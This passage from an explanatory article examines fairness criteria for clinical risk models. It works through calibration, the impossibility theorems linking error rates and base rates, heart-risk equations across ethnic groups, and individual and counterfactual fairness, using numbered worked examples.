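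*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) found no evidence that organisations had deliberately discarded information in this way when building risk scores. In medicine it is more likely to happen by accident. For example, a model that relies on pulse oximeters has less reliable information about Black patients. Comparing AUROC or sensitivity between groups would reveal the problem, but checking calibration would not.

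Calibration is also only as reliable as the recorded outcome, as the score that predicted cost showed. Recalibrating to a flawed record can even make an accurate model worse. Suppose a hospital adopts the original model, which is accurate in both groups, but its doctors have missed a third of the ill patients in Group B at every score. Of the 400 Group B patients with a score of 60%, 240 are ill, but the record lists only 160, or 40%. The hospital's analysts conclude that the model overstates risk in Group B and lower these patients' scores from 60% to 40%. At a threshold of 50%, the model no longer flags any of the 400, including the 240 who are ill.

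Calibrating each group's scores also does not reliably equalize error rates across groups. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models for 16 diseases, found that group-by-group recalibration narrowed the gap in error rates only about half the time. The audit's measure of the gap rose from 0.60 to 0.68 for diabetes and fell from 0.44 to 0.41 for sepsis.

### Measuring calibration in small groups

The simplest check is to divide a group's average predicted risk by the share of its members who had the outcome. The ideal ratio is 1, but a ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out, such as predicted risks that are too high for healthier patients and too low for sicker ones. A calibration curve can reveal these errors because it plots the observed outcome rate at each level of predicted risk. Few patients have the same predicted risk, so researchers sort them into bins or fit a smooth curve. The integrated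 calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between the curve and perfect calibration.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, show that such averages make small groups look worse than they are. Chance pushes the observed rate above or below the true one, and the index counts both as error. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected apparent error at a given score is

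$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of the observed rate. Suppose a model gives a score of 10%, correctly, to 10,000 patients in a large group and 100 in a small one. The standard errors are 0.3 and 3 percentage points, so the apparent errors average 0.24 and 2.4 points. An auditor would think the model ten times worse for the small group, though it is perfect for both. Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose corrections that estimate this excess and remove much of it.

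A small sample can also hide a real error. With 100 patients and a true risk of 10%, the observed rate will usually fall between 4% and 16%. If the model predicted 10% but the group's true risk were 15%, an auditor could easily miss the error.

Treatment causes a different problem, which more patients would not solve. Suppose 1,000 patients would each have a 20% risk without treatment, and doctors give half of them a drug that halves their risk. Then 150 patients have the outcome instead of 200, so a score of 20% looks too high even though it is accurate for untreated patients. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, warn that a model may therefore seem to overestimate risk in whichever group gets more treatment. They compare scores with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment, but its accuracy is limited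 by the data on whom doctors treated and why.

### Heart-risk scores by ethnicity and sex

Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, checked the PREVENT heart-risk equations on 542,848 members of a health system in Southern California. The last column of the table converts their ratios into the actual risk for people with a score of 5%, assuming the ratio is the same at every score.

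| Group | People | Predicted risk divided by observed (95% interval) | Real risk at a score of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 (0.83 to 0.85) | 6.0% |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.95) | 5.8% |
| Asian, all groups | 110,855 | 1.18 (1.14 to 1.21) | 4.2% |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) | 4.7% |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 (1.19 to 1.40) | 3.9% |
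| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 (1.24 to 1.56) | 3.6% |

A shared threshold of 5% would start treatment at a noticeably lower actual risk for Korean patients than for white patients. Preventive drugs taken during the ten years may explain part of the overestimate in Asian groups, but they cannot explain the underestimate for white patients, because treatment lowers the observed rate. Missing data may have contributed to the underestimate, because the researchers counted the roughly 30% of people with no smoking record as non-smokers.

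A fuller version of the equations adds blood sugar, protein in the urine and neighbourhood deprivation where available. It brought the ratio for Asian patients to 0.96, close to ideal, but the ratio for white patients fell to 0.63.

Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, studied 361,778 patients in Northern California and concluded that the equations predicted well across groups. They measured a calibration slope, where 1 is ideal and a slope below 1 means the equations overestimate risk. The slope was 0.84 for Asian patients, 1.16 for Black patients and 1.18 for white patients. The equations therefore underestimated risk for Black and white patients by similar amounts, which is close to sufficiency without calibration. One correction would serve both groups, but it would make the overestimate for Asian patients worse.

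Both studies found that the equations overestimate risk for Chinese, Korean and Filipino patients. For Filipino patients, the overestimate was small in the southern study (ratio 1.06) and apparently larger in the northern one (slope 0.77). The northern study's estimate for Puerto Rican patients is very imprecise. Only 44 of the 861 had a cardiovascular event, and the interval for their slope ran from 0.54 to 1.36, which is consistent with either a large overestimate or a sizeable underestimate.

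In China, by contrast, *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (2026) found that PREVENT underestimated men's risk and was accurate for women. A correction fitted to Chinese patients in California could therefore make the scores less accurate for men in China. Calibration can also differ between samples from the same country. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (2026) tested Singapore's national heart-risk score in two groups of residents and found that it overestimated risk for Chinese and Indian men in only one of them.

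## Why the criteria cannot all hold at once

The model in the two-group example is calibrated in both groups, but it finds 60% of ill patients in Group A and 80% in Group B. Better design could not have removed every such gap. When base rates differ between groups, the rates that the criteria compare depend on each other mathematically, so equalizing some makes others unequal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the problem to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they contradicted each other.

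### One equation links the rates

In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova published an equation that makes the conflict easy to see. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, use it as their starting point. With $p$ for the base rate and PPV for positive predictive value, it is

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}.$$

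The equation comes from counting patients. In a group of $N$ patients, $pN$ are ill, and the model flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. For each of these true positives, there are on average $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the $(1-p)N$ healthy patients gives the false positive rate.

For Group A, the equation gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.60 = 0.10. For Group B, it gives 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.80 = 0.229. Both values match the example's results table.

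The first factor, $p/(1-p)$, is the odds of being ill, and it is 1.7 times as high in Group B as in Group A. If the two groups have the same sensitivity and the same positive predictive value, healthy people in B must get false alarms 1.7 times as often as those in A. A hospital can equalize any two of the three rates by withholding some flags or adding some at random, but the third will then differ between the groups.

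| Rates made equal | Sensitivity (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Positive predictive value (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and positive predictive value | 60% / 60% | 10% / 17% | 60% / 60% |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 64% / 64% | 18% / 18% | 47% / 60% |
| False positive rate and positive predictive value | 60% / 35% | 10% / 10% | 60% / 60% |

Paulus and Kent illustrate the same conflict with a test that has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Among patients with a positive result, half are ill in a group with a base rate of 20%, and about 63% are ill in a group with a base rate of 30%. Among patients with a negative result, about 6% are ill in the first group and 10% in the second. For each result to indicate the same probability of illness in both groups, the test would need a false positive rate of about 39% in the second group, rather than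 20%.

Chouldechova's equation allows an exception for tests that never give a false alarm, because their positive predictive value is 100% and their false positive rate is zero, whatever the base rate. If such a test detects exactly half of the ill patients in each group, all three rates are equal across the groups, although the test is far from perfect. But 11% of the unflagged patients in Group A are ill (100 of 900), compared with 18% in Group B (150 of 850). Calibration within groups rules out this exception because it also applies to unflagged patients.

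### Two lines that meet only at perfect prediction

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is about the scores themselves, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Its three criteria are calibration within groups, the same average score for ill patients in both groups, and the same average score for healthy patients in both groups.

Let $y$ be the average score of a group's ill patients and $x$ the average score of its healthy patients. If the score is calibrated, adding up everyone's scores gives the number of ill patients in the group. Dividing by the size of the group gives

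$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p.$$

In Group A, 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.20. In Group B, 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.214 = 0.30. Rearranged, the equation is

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y),$$

which is a straight line for each group: $x = 0.25(1-y)$ for A and $x = 0.43(1-y)$ for B. If ill patients average 0.50 in both groups, healthy patients must average 0.125 in A and 0.214 in B. If a much better model raises the average for ill patients to 0.90 in both groups, healthy patients average 0.025 and 0.043. The gap shrinks but doesn't close until $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, where the lines meet. No score can be above 1 or below 0, so at that point every ill patient has a score of 1 and every healthy patient a score of 0.

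The theorem assumes a yes-or-no outcome, base rates that differ between groups, and little else. It holds whether or not the model receives the patient's group, uses random choices or has unlimited data. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the true risk for every combination of features is known, so better estimates would not help. The theorem also applies to probabilities that a doctor writes down by hand.

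The criteria can also conflict without full calibration, because the proof uses only each group's average score. Smola and Smola show that it is enough for the average score to miss the base rate by the same amount in both groups, a result they credit to Stewart and colleagues. The same conflict therefore applies to a model that overstates average risk by five percentage points in each group.

Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that more women than men carry. Unless the test is perfect, it must have at least one of three flaws. Its probabilities are skewed for at least one sex, its average score for non-carriers is higher in one sex than the other, or its average score for carriers is higher in one sex than the other. Learning more about the disease would not change this unless it made the test perfect.

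### Each pair of criteria

Adding demographic parity makes matters worse. A group's flagging rate is

$$\text{flagging rate} = \text{false positive rate} + p \times (\text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}).$$

Under equalized odds, only $p$ differs between the groups, so the model in the second row of the table above flags 27% of Group A and 32% of Group B. To remove this difference as well, the hospital would have to make sensitivity equal to the false positive rate. The model would then flag ill and healthy people equally often, which is no better than chance at identifying who is ill.

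Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, which requires each group's average score to match its base rate. Smola and Smola prove general versions of all three conflicts for groups with different base rates.

| Criteria, applied to the whole score | What can satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only a score unrelated to the outcome |
| Equalized odds and calibration | Only a perfect score |
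| Demographic parity and calibration | Nothing, not even a perfect score |

These results concern the whole distribution of scores, but versions of the criteria based only on flags can be compatible. For example, cutting Group B's flagging rate to 20% satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity, because the positive predictive value stays at 60% in both groups. Whether two criteria are incompatible can therefore depend on which versions are meant.

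Demographic parity also forces a model to make errors it could otherwise avoid. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a theorem by Zhao and Gordon that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. In the example, that difference is ten percentage points, so even a model that could predict every outcome correctly would have to make some errors, for instance by leaving 100 ill patients in Group B unflagged.

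A weak model can look fair for the reason given in the first row. Zanna and Sano (2024), in *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Prediction Models*, trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care on data from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the MIMIC-IV database. It predicted death about equally often for patients under and over 60 (a ratio of 1.008), although older patients die more often, and the share of deaths it missed differed by only 0.6 percentage points between the two groups. But its AUROC was only 0.60, so it barely distinguished patients who would die from those who would survive. An auditor who looked only at the two fairness measures might have preferred it to a much better model.

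The same conflict limits attempts to remove group information from a model's internal features, which some developers of X-ray models make. When base rates differ, features cannot help predict the outcome if their distribution is the same in both groups overall, among ill patients and among healthy patients. Smola and Smola prove this with the same argument that rules out a useful score. These methods can still reduce gaps, but only if some group differences remain in the features.

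### Why a longer checklist does not settle it

Smola and Smola prove that checking a model against a finite list of criteria cannot certify that it is fair, even if the criteria are compatible. If a model passes every check on the list but the groups' data still differ, it fails some check that is not on the list. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal.

Suppose an auditor confirms that two groups have the same share of patients with scores above 10% and the same share above 20%. Most patients with scores between 10% and 20% could still be at 12% in one group and 18% in the other. At a threshold of 15%, the model would then flag the second group more often. The auditor could add a check at 15%, but the groups could still differ at thresholds between 15% and 20%.

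The general proof uses the same idea. Each check requires the average of some quantity to be equal in both groups. If there are $m$ checks and patients are divided into $m+2$ types, the shares of the types in a group must satisfy $m+1$ equations, one for each check and one requiring the shares to add up to 100%. There are more unknown shares than equations, so the mix of types can change without changing the result of any check.

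The theorem assumes that the data can take infinitely many values. With only two possible scores, as in the example, comparing one flagging rate per group is enough to check demographic parity completely. The theorem also covers only comparisons between groups, not definitions of fairness that concern individuals or causes.

The theorem sets a very strict standard of fairness, because the list of checks has to prove that the groups' data are identical. Women and men have different haemoglobin levels, and nobody would call a model unfair for that reason alone. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. A short list can also detect most of the difference between groups. In their three datasets, on income and reoffending, between 2 and 30 well-chosen checks left only 10% of it undetected, by the paper's squared measure. The theorem is a good reason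 not to call a model "certified fair", but it doesn't make a short list of relevant checks useless.

### Equal base rates are not enough

When base rates are equal, a model can satisfy calibration and both conditions on average scores, but it won't necessarily do so. Giving every patient the base rate as their score always satisfies all three, but a doctor can't use that score to distinguish patients who are ill from those who aren't.

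Brian Hedden's coin example shows how much information an algorithm may have to give up to meet all three conditions. The two rooms have equal base rates and calibrated scores, but people whose coins land heads have an average score of 69% in Room A and 52% in Room B. The algorithm could lower Room A's average to 52% and stay calibrated by keeping the true score for about 11% of the people there, chosen at random, and giving everyone else in the room a score of 50%. This would meet all three conditions, but it would discard most of the information the algorithm had about Room A and leave nobody in Room B better off.

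Kleinberg and colleagues prove that an informative solution of this kind exists only if one informative, calibrated set of scores favours one group and another set favours the other, or if some such set favours neither. If everyone with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### How much a small tolerance helps

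No hospital needs its rates to match to the last decimal, so it matters how quickly the conflict fades when small differences are acceptable. Subtracting Group A's equation for average scores from Group B's gives an exact answer for calibrated models, a special case of a formula in Smola and Smola:

$$p_B\,(y_B-y_A) + (1-p_B)\,(x_B-x_A) = (p_B-p_A)\,(1-y_A+x_A).$$

The left side is a weighted average of the gap between the groups' ill patients and the gap between their healthy patients. The right side is the difference in base rates multiplied by a measure of the model's imperfection, $1-y_A+x_A$. This measure is 0 for a perfect model and 1 for a calibrated model that gives everyone in the group the same score. For Group A it is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, so the average gap must be 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5 percentage points. The actual gaps are 10 points among ill patients and 6.4 points among healthy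 ones, and their weighted average is 7.5.

If the base rates are close or the model is very accurate, the gaps can therefore be small. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$, then either the base rates differ by at most

$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\!\left(1,\; 3\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\tfrac{3}{4}\right),$$

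or the average score of ill patients is at least $1-f(\varepsilon)$ in both groups. This sounds more restrictive than it is. With a tolerance of 5%, $f$ is about 0.32, so the theorem says nothing about groups with base rates of 20% and 30%. It starts to restrict them only at a tolerance below 1%.

Bell and colleagues studied the effect of letting performance measures differ between groups by amounts a practitioner might accept. They listed combinations of sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value in whole percentages, and counted those that satisfied Chouldechova's equation for two groups. Across all pairs of base rates, they counted 3,640 combinations when the three measures had to be equal between groups, and 199,314 when the measures could differ by up to ten percentage points. When the measures could differ by up to five points, many combinations still satisfied the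 equation if the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

They then looked for fair selections in five real datasets covering education, loans, diabetes and census data. In each selection, 70% of the people had to have the outcome, and each of the three rates could differ only by a small margin between groups. For 29 of the 32 combinations of outcome and attribute, at least one selection size met both conditions.

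This is encouraging, but the search used each person's actual outcome to build the list. It shows that a fair selection exists, but Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model could find it in advance. Some of the successes also have little practical value. In the diabetes data, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the disease, and the only fair lists contained 5% to 10% of the patients. If a list contains 10% of the patients and 70% of them have diabetes, it finds only about 11% of the people with the disease. Sensitivity is easy to equalize when a model misses nearly everyone with the disease, because it is close to zero in both groups.

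The two-group example also has a solution if we allow a tolerance of five points. The hospital flags 20 of Group A's low-risk patients at random and leaves 100 of Group B's 400 high-risk patients unflagged.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.0% | 60.0% | 1.0 point |
| False positive rate | 12.3% | 17.1% | 4.9 points |
| Positive predictive value | 55.5% | 60.0% | 4.5 points |

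The hospital can now report that all three criteria hold approximately. But it misses 198 ill patients instead of 140, and the only benefit is 22 fewer false alarms. The approximate theorems are therefore consistent with the findings of Bell and colleagues. A modest tolerance often makes the criteria compatible in principle, but meeting them with an existing model can still mean withholding flags from people who are probably ill.

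Dai and Xiao argue that developers should keep conflicting metrics, because each represents a different view of fairness, and set an acceptable tolerance for each. This is sensible for reporting, because missed illnesses and false alarms affect different patients and need separate figures. It helps less when a hospital has to set a threshold, because choosing the tolerances then means deciding how much weight to give each kind of error.

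### The conflict is large for age and small for sex

The strength of the conflict depends on the attribute as well as the model. In Zanna and Sano's MIMIC-III data, patients died in hospital in 13.2% of intensive-care stays. The death rate was 13.5% for women and 13.0% for men, but it rose steadily with age, from 5.6% for patients aged 18–29 to 21.8% for those aged 90 or over.

The same table lists 46.4% for married patients, 19.3% for single patients and 17.4% for widowed patients. These figures are probably each group's share of all deaths. They cannot be death rates, because married patients made up nearly half of the sample, and a 46.4% death rate among them alone would push the overall rate above 20%. If the figures are shares, the death rates are roughly 13% for married patients, 10% for single patients and 16% for widowed patients, the same order as in MIMIC-IV. The shares add up to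 only 91%, probably because the table leaves out patients with no recorded marital status. The comparison below therefore uses the MIMIC-IV death rates for marital status and race.

The last column applies the formula for average gaps to a calibrated model with an imperfection of 0.75, as in Group A.

| Groups compared | Database | Death rates | Difference | Average gap in scores, in percentage points |
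|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | MIMIC-III | 13.5% and 13.0% | 0.5 points | 0.4 |
| White and Black patients | MIMIC-IV | 6.6% and 5.9% | 0.7 points | 0.5 |
| Widowed and single patients | MIMIC-IV | 9.9% and 5.5% | 4.4 points | 3.3 |
| Medicare and private insurance | MIMIC-III | 15.3% and 10.2% | 5.1 points | 3.8 |
| Aged 90 or over and aged 18 to 29 | MIMIC-III | 21.8% and 5.6% | 16.2 points | 12.2 |

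For sex and for this comparison by race, the theorem is almost irrelevant to predicting deaths in intensive care, so it cannot explain a large gap between women and men. If a model scores women five points higher than men, both among patients who die and among those who survive, the difference in base rates can explain at most half a point of the gap, so the model must be miscalibrated for at least one sex. If it scores women higher than men among patients who die but lower among those who survive, it may be better at distinguishing the two outcomes in women.

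For age, large gaps are unavoidable unless the model is extremely accurate or its scores are wrong for some ages.

The size of the conflict also depends on the outcome being predicted, and sex can produce a very large conflict for outcomes such as breast cancer. Combining attributes tends to make the conflict worse. Bell and colleagues prove that the largest difference in base rates between groups defined by two attributes, such as race and sex, is at least as large as the largest difference between groups defined by either attribute alone.

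### When the difference in base rates is itself in doubt

These theorems apply to the recorded outcomes, whether or not they are correct, so an apparent conflict may come from errors in the record. Suppose 30% of patients are ill in each of two groups, and a model has a sensitivity of 80%, a false positive rate of 22.9% and a positive predictive value of 60% in both. Doctors have diagnosed every ill patient in the first group but, at every score, only two-thirds of those in the second. When calculated from recorded diagnoses, the model's sensitivity in the second group is still 80%, but its false positive rate rises to 30% and its positive predictive value falls to 40%.

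| | First group | Second group, according to the record | Second group, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 22.9% | 30% | 22.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The model treats the groups equally by every criterion, and the extra false alarms in the second group are patients with undiagnosed disease. An auditor would still conclude that the model raises too many false alarms in that group and might cite the impossibility theorem as the reason. Missed diagnoses can also do the reverse and hide a real difference in base rates, as in the earlier example. Before accepting a trade-off between criteria, a hospital should therefore check whether doctors look for the disease equally often in both groups.

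Differences between groups can also depend on who is in the dataset. In the diabetes data that Bell and colleagues used, 62% of the people had the disease, far more than in any general population, because the data came from a questionnaire at a diabetes hospital. The gap between women and men in those data may be due more to who went to the hospital than to how common diabetes is in each sex.

Social conditions explain part of many differences in base rates between racial groups, but they don't explain why men rarely get breast cancer, and they explain little of why people over 90 die more often than people in their twenties. Bell and colleagues describe societal bias as the ultimate cause of differences in base rates, which is too broad a claim for medicine.

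The theorem still applies when a difference in illness rates between groups is real and unjust, for example because one group breathes more polluted air. Those patients need treatment for their illness, and lowering their scores to match another group's would hide that need. Cleaner air would reduce both the injustice and the conflict between the criteria, but probably not in time to help the patients the model is scoring now.

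Paulus and Kent draw a more sceptical conclusion from the theorems. They argue that if fair decisions are possible at all, both fair and unfair decisions will produce unequal results by some criterion, so unequal rates alone cannot prove unfairness without an account of what caused them. The argument is sound, but the rates can still be useful evidence, because a gap larger than the base rates can explain needs another explanation.

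Paulus and Kent acknowledge that ordinary patient data cannot establish causes without assumptions that nobody can verify. Even complete knowledge of the causes might not end the dispute, because anti-discrimination law has two goals that can conflict. One is to stop decision-makers from treating people differently because of their group, and the other is to reduce the disadvantages that groups already have.

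## Whether a prediction would change if the patient belonged to another group

The criteria that conflict all compare rates between groups, and a model can satisfy any of them while giving very different predictions to two nearly identical patients. Two other definitions compare predictions for individuals. Individual fairness compares a patient's prediction with those for similar patients, and counterfactual fairness compares it with the prediction she would have received had she belonged to another group.

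### Similar patients, similar predictions

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that people who are similar for the task at hand get similar treatment:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y).$$

Here $d(x,y)$ is a distance from 0 to 1 that measures how different patients $x$ and $y$ are for this decision, $M(x)$ is the probability of each possible decision for patient $x$, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ can be the difference between the two patients' chances of being flagged. If the patients are at a distance of 0.05, those chances may differ by at most five percentage points.

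An ordinary threshold fails this test because it can treat practically identical patients differently. With a threshold of 10%, a patient with a predicted risk of 9.9% never gets a flag, while a patient at 10.1% always does. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow random decisions, so that the chance of a flag can rise gradually with risk. A hospital that doesn't want random decisions could apply the condition to the scores instead. A model that gives everyone the same score always passes, so the definition needs to be paired with a separate measure of usefulness.

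Whether an equation is fair depends almost entirely on what $d$ compares. For 55-year-olds with a creatinine of 1.2, the 2021 kidney equation gives 71 for a man and 53 for a woman. If $d$ compares blood tests, this man and woman are identical, so the equation is unfair because it gives them different results. If $d$ compares kidney function, the man's closest match is a woman with a creatinine of about 0.94, and an equation that ignored sex would be unfair because it would give those two patients different results.

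Dwork and colleagues want the measure of similarity to be public, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could propose it. They admit that finding this measure is among the hardest parts of their approach. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that in many realistic settings the measure will not be a simple function of the recorded features. For example, two patients may be in equal pain, but only one may have it on record.

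Dwork and colleagues compare people as they are, whereas *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) compares them as they would be in a world without the unjust effects of the protected attribute. Two patients whose lung function differs only because one grew up breathing polluted air would be alike in that world, but a doctor has to treat them based on their actual lung function.

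### Changing the group and what follows from it

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. For a patient with features $x$ in group $a$, and any other group $a'$, the condition is

$$P(\hat Y_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat Y_{a} = y \mid x, a) \quad \text{for every possible prediction } y.$$

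$\hat Y_{a'}$ is the prediction the patient would get if their group changed to $a'$ and everything group membership affects in the causal model changed accordingly. The patient's background factors, which nothing else in the model affects, stay the same.

To work out those consequences, one needs a diagram of what causes what. A simple one for marital status is

$$\text{marital status} \to \text{income} \to \text{access to care} \to \text{outcome},$$

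with another arrow directly from marital status to access to care, because a spouse may drive the patient to appointments.

Suppose that each additional $10,000 of income leads to one more check-up a year. Suppose also that widowhood lowers a patient's income by $10,000 and, apart from the effect of lower income, reduces check-ups by one a year. A model that does not use marital status predicts the risk of a hospital stay as 40% minus five percentage points for each check-up. It predicts a 35% risk for a widow with an income of $30,000 who had one check-up last year.

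The analyst first infers the patient's background factors from her record. A widow with her income would usually have two check-ups and she had one, so the analyst treats her as someone who has one fewer than most. The analyst then changes her marital status to married, and finally recalculates everything that depends on marital status.

| What changes | Income | Check-ups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
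| Nothing | $30,000 | 1 | 35% |
| Only the entry for marital status | $30,000 | 1 | 35% |
| Marital status and its direct effect on check-ups | $30,000 | 2 | 30% |
| Marital status and its effect through income | $40,000 | 2 | 30% |
| Marital status and everything that follows | $40,000 | 3 | 25% |

The model appears to treat her fairly if only the entry changes, but if the consequences change too, her score falls by ten points and the model fails. The two rows in between show path-specific effects, which count only some of the routes from the attribute to the score. A hospital has to decide which routes are unfair, because the diagram doesn't settle this. It might decide, for example, that the lack of a lift to the clinic is an unfair influence and that income is an acceptable one.

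For the man with a creatinine of 1.2, the two tests disagree in the opposite direction. Changing only the sex on his form lowers his kidney estimate from 71 to 53. But if he had been a woman with equally healthy kidneys, he would have had less muscle and so a creatinine of about 0.94. His estimate would then have stayed at about 71, assuming that muscle explains the whole sex difference in the equation. Including sex can therefore make a model counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars, which members of one race prefer for reasons unrelated to safety.

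The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to use only facts that the attribute does not affect, but in many problems there are few such facts. Otherwise the developer has to estimate the background factors, which makes the predictions somewhat less accurate. When Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students, the typical error was 0.873 for a model that used all the data, and 0.918 and 0.929 for their two fair models.

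In medicine, counterfactual fairness can do more serious harm. A counterfactually fair model might predict a 25% risk for the widow whether or not her husband had died. If her real risk is 35% and a nurse visits everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, she loses the visit because the model has removed the effect of her husband's death. Kusner and colleagues argue that their definition makes the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity irrelevant, because it replaces the recorded outcome with something the attribute does not influence. That replacement is reasonable when the outcome is a grade or an arrest record that reflects prejudice, but much less reasonable when it is the illness that needs treatment.

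### A trial on hospital records

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) addresses part of this problem by changing the definition so that the prediction has to stay the same only if the patient's outcome would also have stayed the same. This is an individual counterpart of equalized odds, and it allows a higher score for someone whose group membership would have led to a worse outcome.

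Researchers tested this kind of fairness on 129,633 adults admitted to hospital at Stanford, predicting death in hospital (2.3% of patients) and stays of a week or more (20.1%). They assumed that the protected attribute and some unobserved background factors together produce both the patient's record and the outcome. They trained a neural network to estimate each patient's background factors and simulate the same patient in another group. They then trained a prediction model with a penalty for giving the real and simulated patients different scores when both had the same outcome.

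These are the AUROCs when race or ethnicity was the protected attribute:

| | Long stay | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| New training method, no penalty | 0.843 | 0.859 |
| New training method, largest penalty | 0.843 | 0.800 |

Without the penalty, a Black patient's predicted chance of a long stay fell, on average, when the simulation changed the patient to any other group. The penalty nearly removed such differences. Predictive performance was almost unchanged for long stays but dropped sharply for deaths. More than a third of that drop appeared before any penalty was applied, probably because the simulated patients were a poor guide to such a rare outcome.

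The simulation also treated "Unknown" as a race. In these data, 7.2% of patients of unknown race died, compared with about 2% in the other groups, and the mortality model's scores changed noticeably when the simulation moved patients into or out of that category. It is unclear what it would mean for a patient to have been of unknown race. If many of these patients were too ill to state their race, as in the Boston data, then illness affected the race entry, which is the reverse of what the assumed diagram shows.

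Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their model is fair only according to the simulation, and that it could be unfair in reality.

### What would have happened without treatment

Another kind of counterfactual keeps the patient's group the same and changes the treatment. Treatment can make an accurate score look miscalibrated, and it distorts error rates in a similar way.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 patients would have the outcome without treatment, and the model flags 80 of them. Nobody in Group A gets treatment. In Group B, doctors treat 60 of the 80 flagged patients, and treatment prevents the outcome in 40. Group B then has 60 patients with the outcome, 40 of them flagged, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%, and the 40 patients whose outcome was prevented are counted as false positives.

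Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, define error rates by $Y^0$, the outcome a patient would have without treatment. The share of missed cases in group $a$, for example, becomes

$$P(\hat Y = 0 \mid Y^0 = 1, A = a).$$

They estimate it from untreated patients only, weighting each by $1/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the estimated chance that such a patient gets treatment. In Group B, flagged patients had a 75% chance of treatment, so each of the 20 untreated ones counts as four. Together they stand for all 80 flagged patients, and the sensitivity is 80% again.

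The method works only if every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated and the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices. Wastvedt and colleagues used it to check a COVID-19 risk model on 3,519 patients in the American Midwest. The treatment was transfer to a special COVID-19 hospital. They summarised the gaps in error rates between groups by their average, maximum and variance, and compared each figure with the values they got by shuffling patients' group labels at random. With a tolerance of 0.1, the average and maximum indicated unfairness, but the variance did not. Most of the gap was between patients under 55 and older ones. There were too few younger Black patients to calculate a confidence interval for their missed cases.

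### Can the group change while the patient stays the same?

Wastvedt and colleagues chose not to imagine patients with another race or gender, partly because the necessary assumptions are hard to establish. A doctor can't change a patient's race the way they can change a treatment. A change of race at birth could also alter the patient's parents, neighbourhood and schooling, leaving little of the original person, while a change only in the mind of the doctor reading the chart would leave nearly everything the same. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone first has to choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours.

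Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many narrower changes, some of which are possible on their own, such as changing the name on a job application. This is a good defence of studying those narrower changes, but it also suggests that an auditor should specify which change they mean, since "if she had been white" could refer to any of them.

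The question is harder still for age, because a man of 85 would not have the same heart or kidneys at 40, and hardly anyone thinks his predicted risk of death should be the same. It does make sense to ask the narrower question of whether a doctor would offer him surgery if he were just as frail but his chart said 70.

Of the four attributes, marital status is the easiest to imagine changing, because the same person can marry, divorce or lose a spouse as an adult, and researchers can compare their health before and after. Widowhood comes closest to a natural experiment because patients seldom cause it, although the habits and infections that couples share can affect both partners' health. Divorce is less informative because illness can break up a marriage. Researchers must still choose which alternative to consider, since a widow could instead have been married, divorced or never married,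 and her income might differ in each case.

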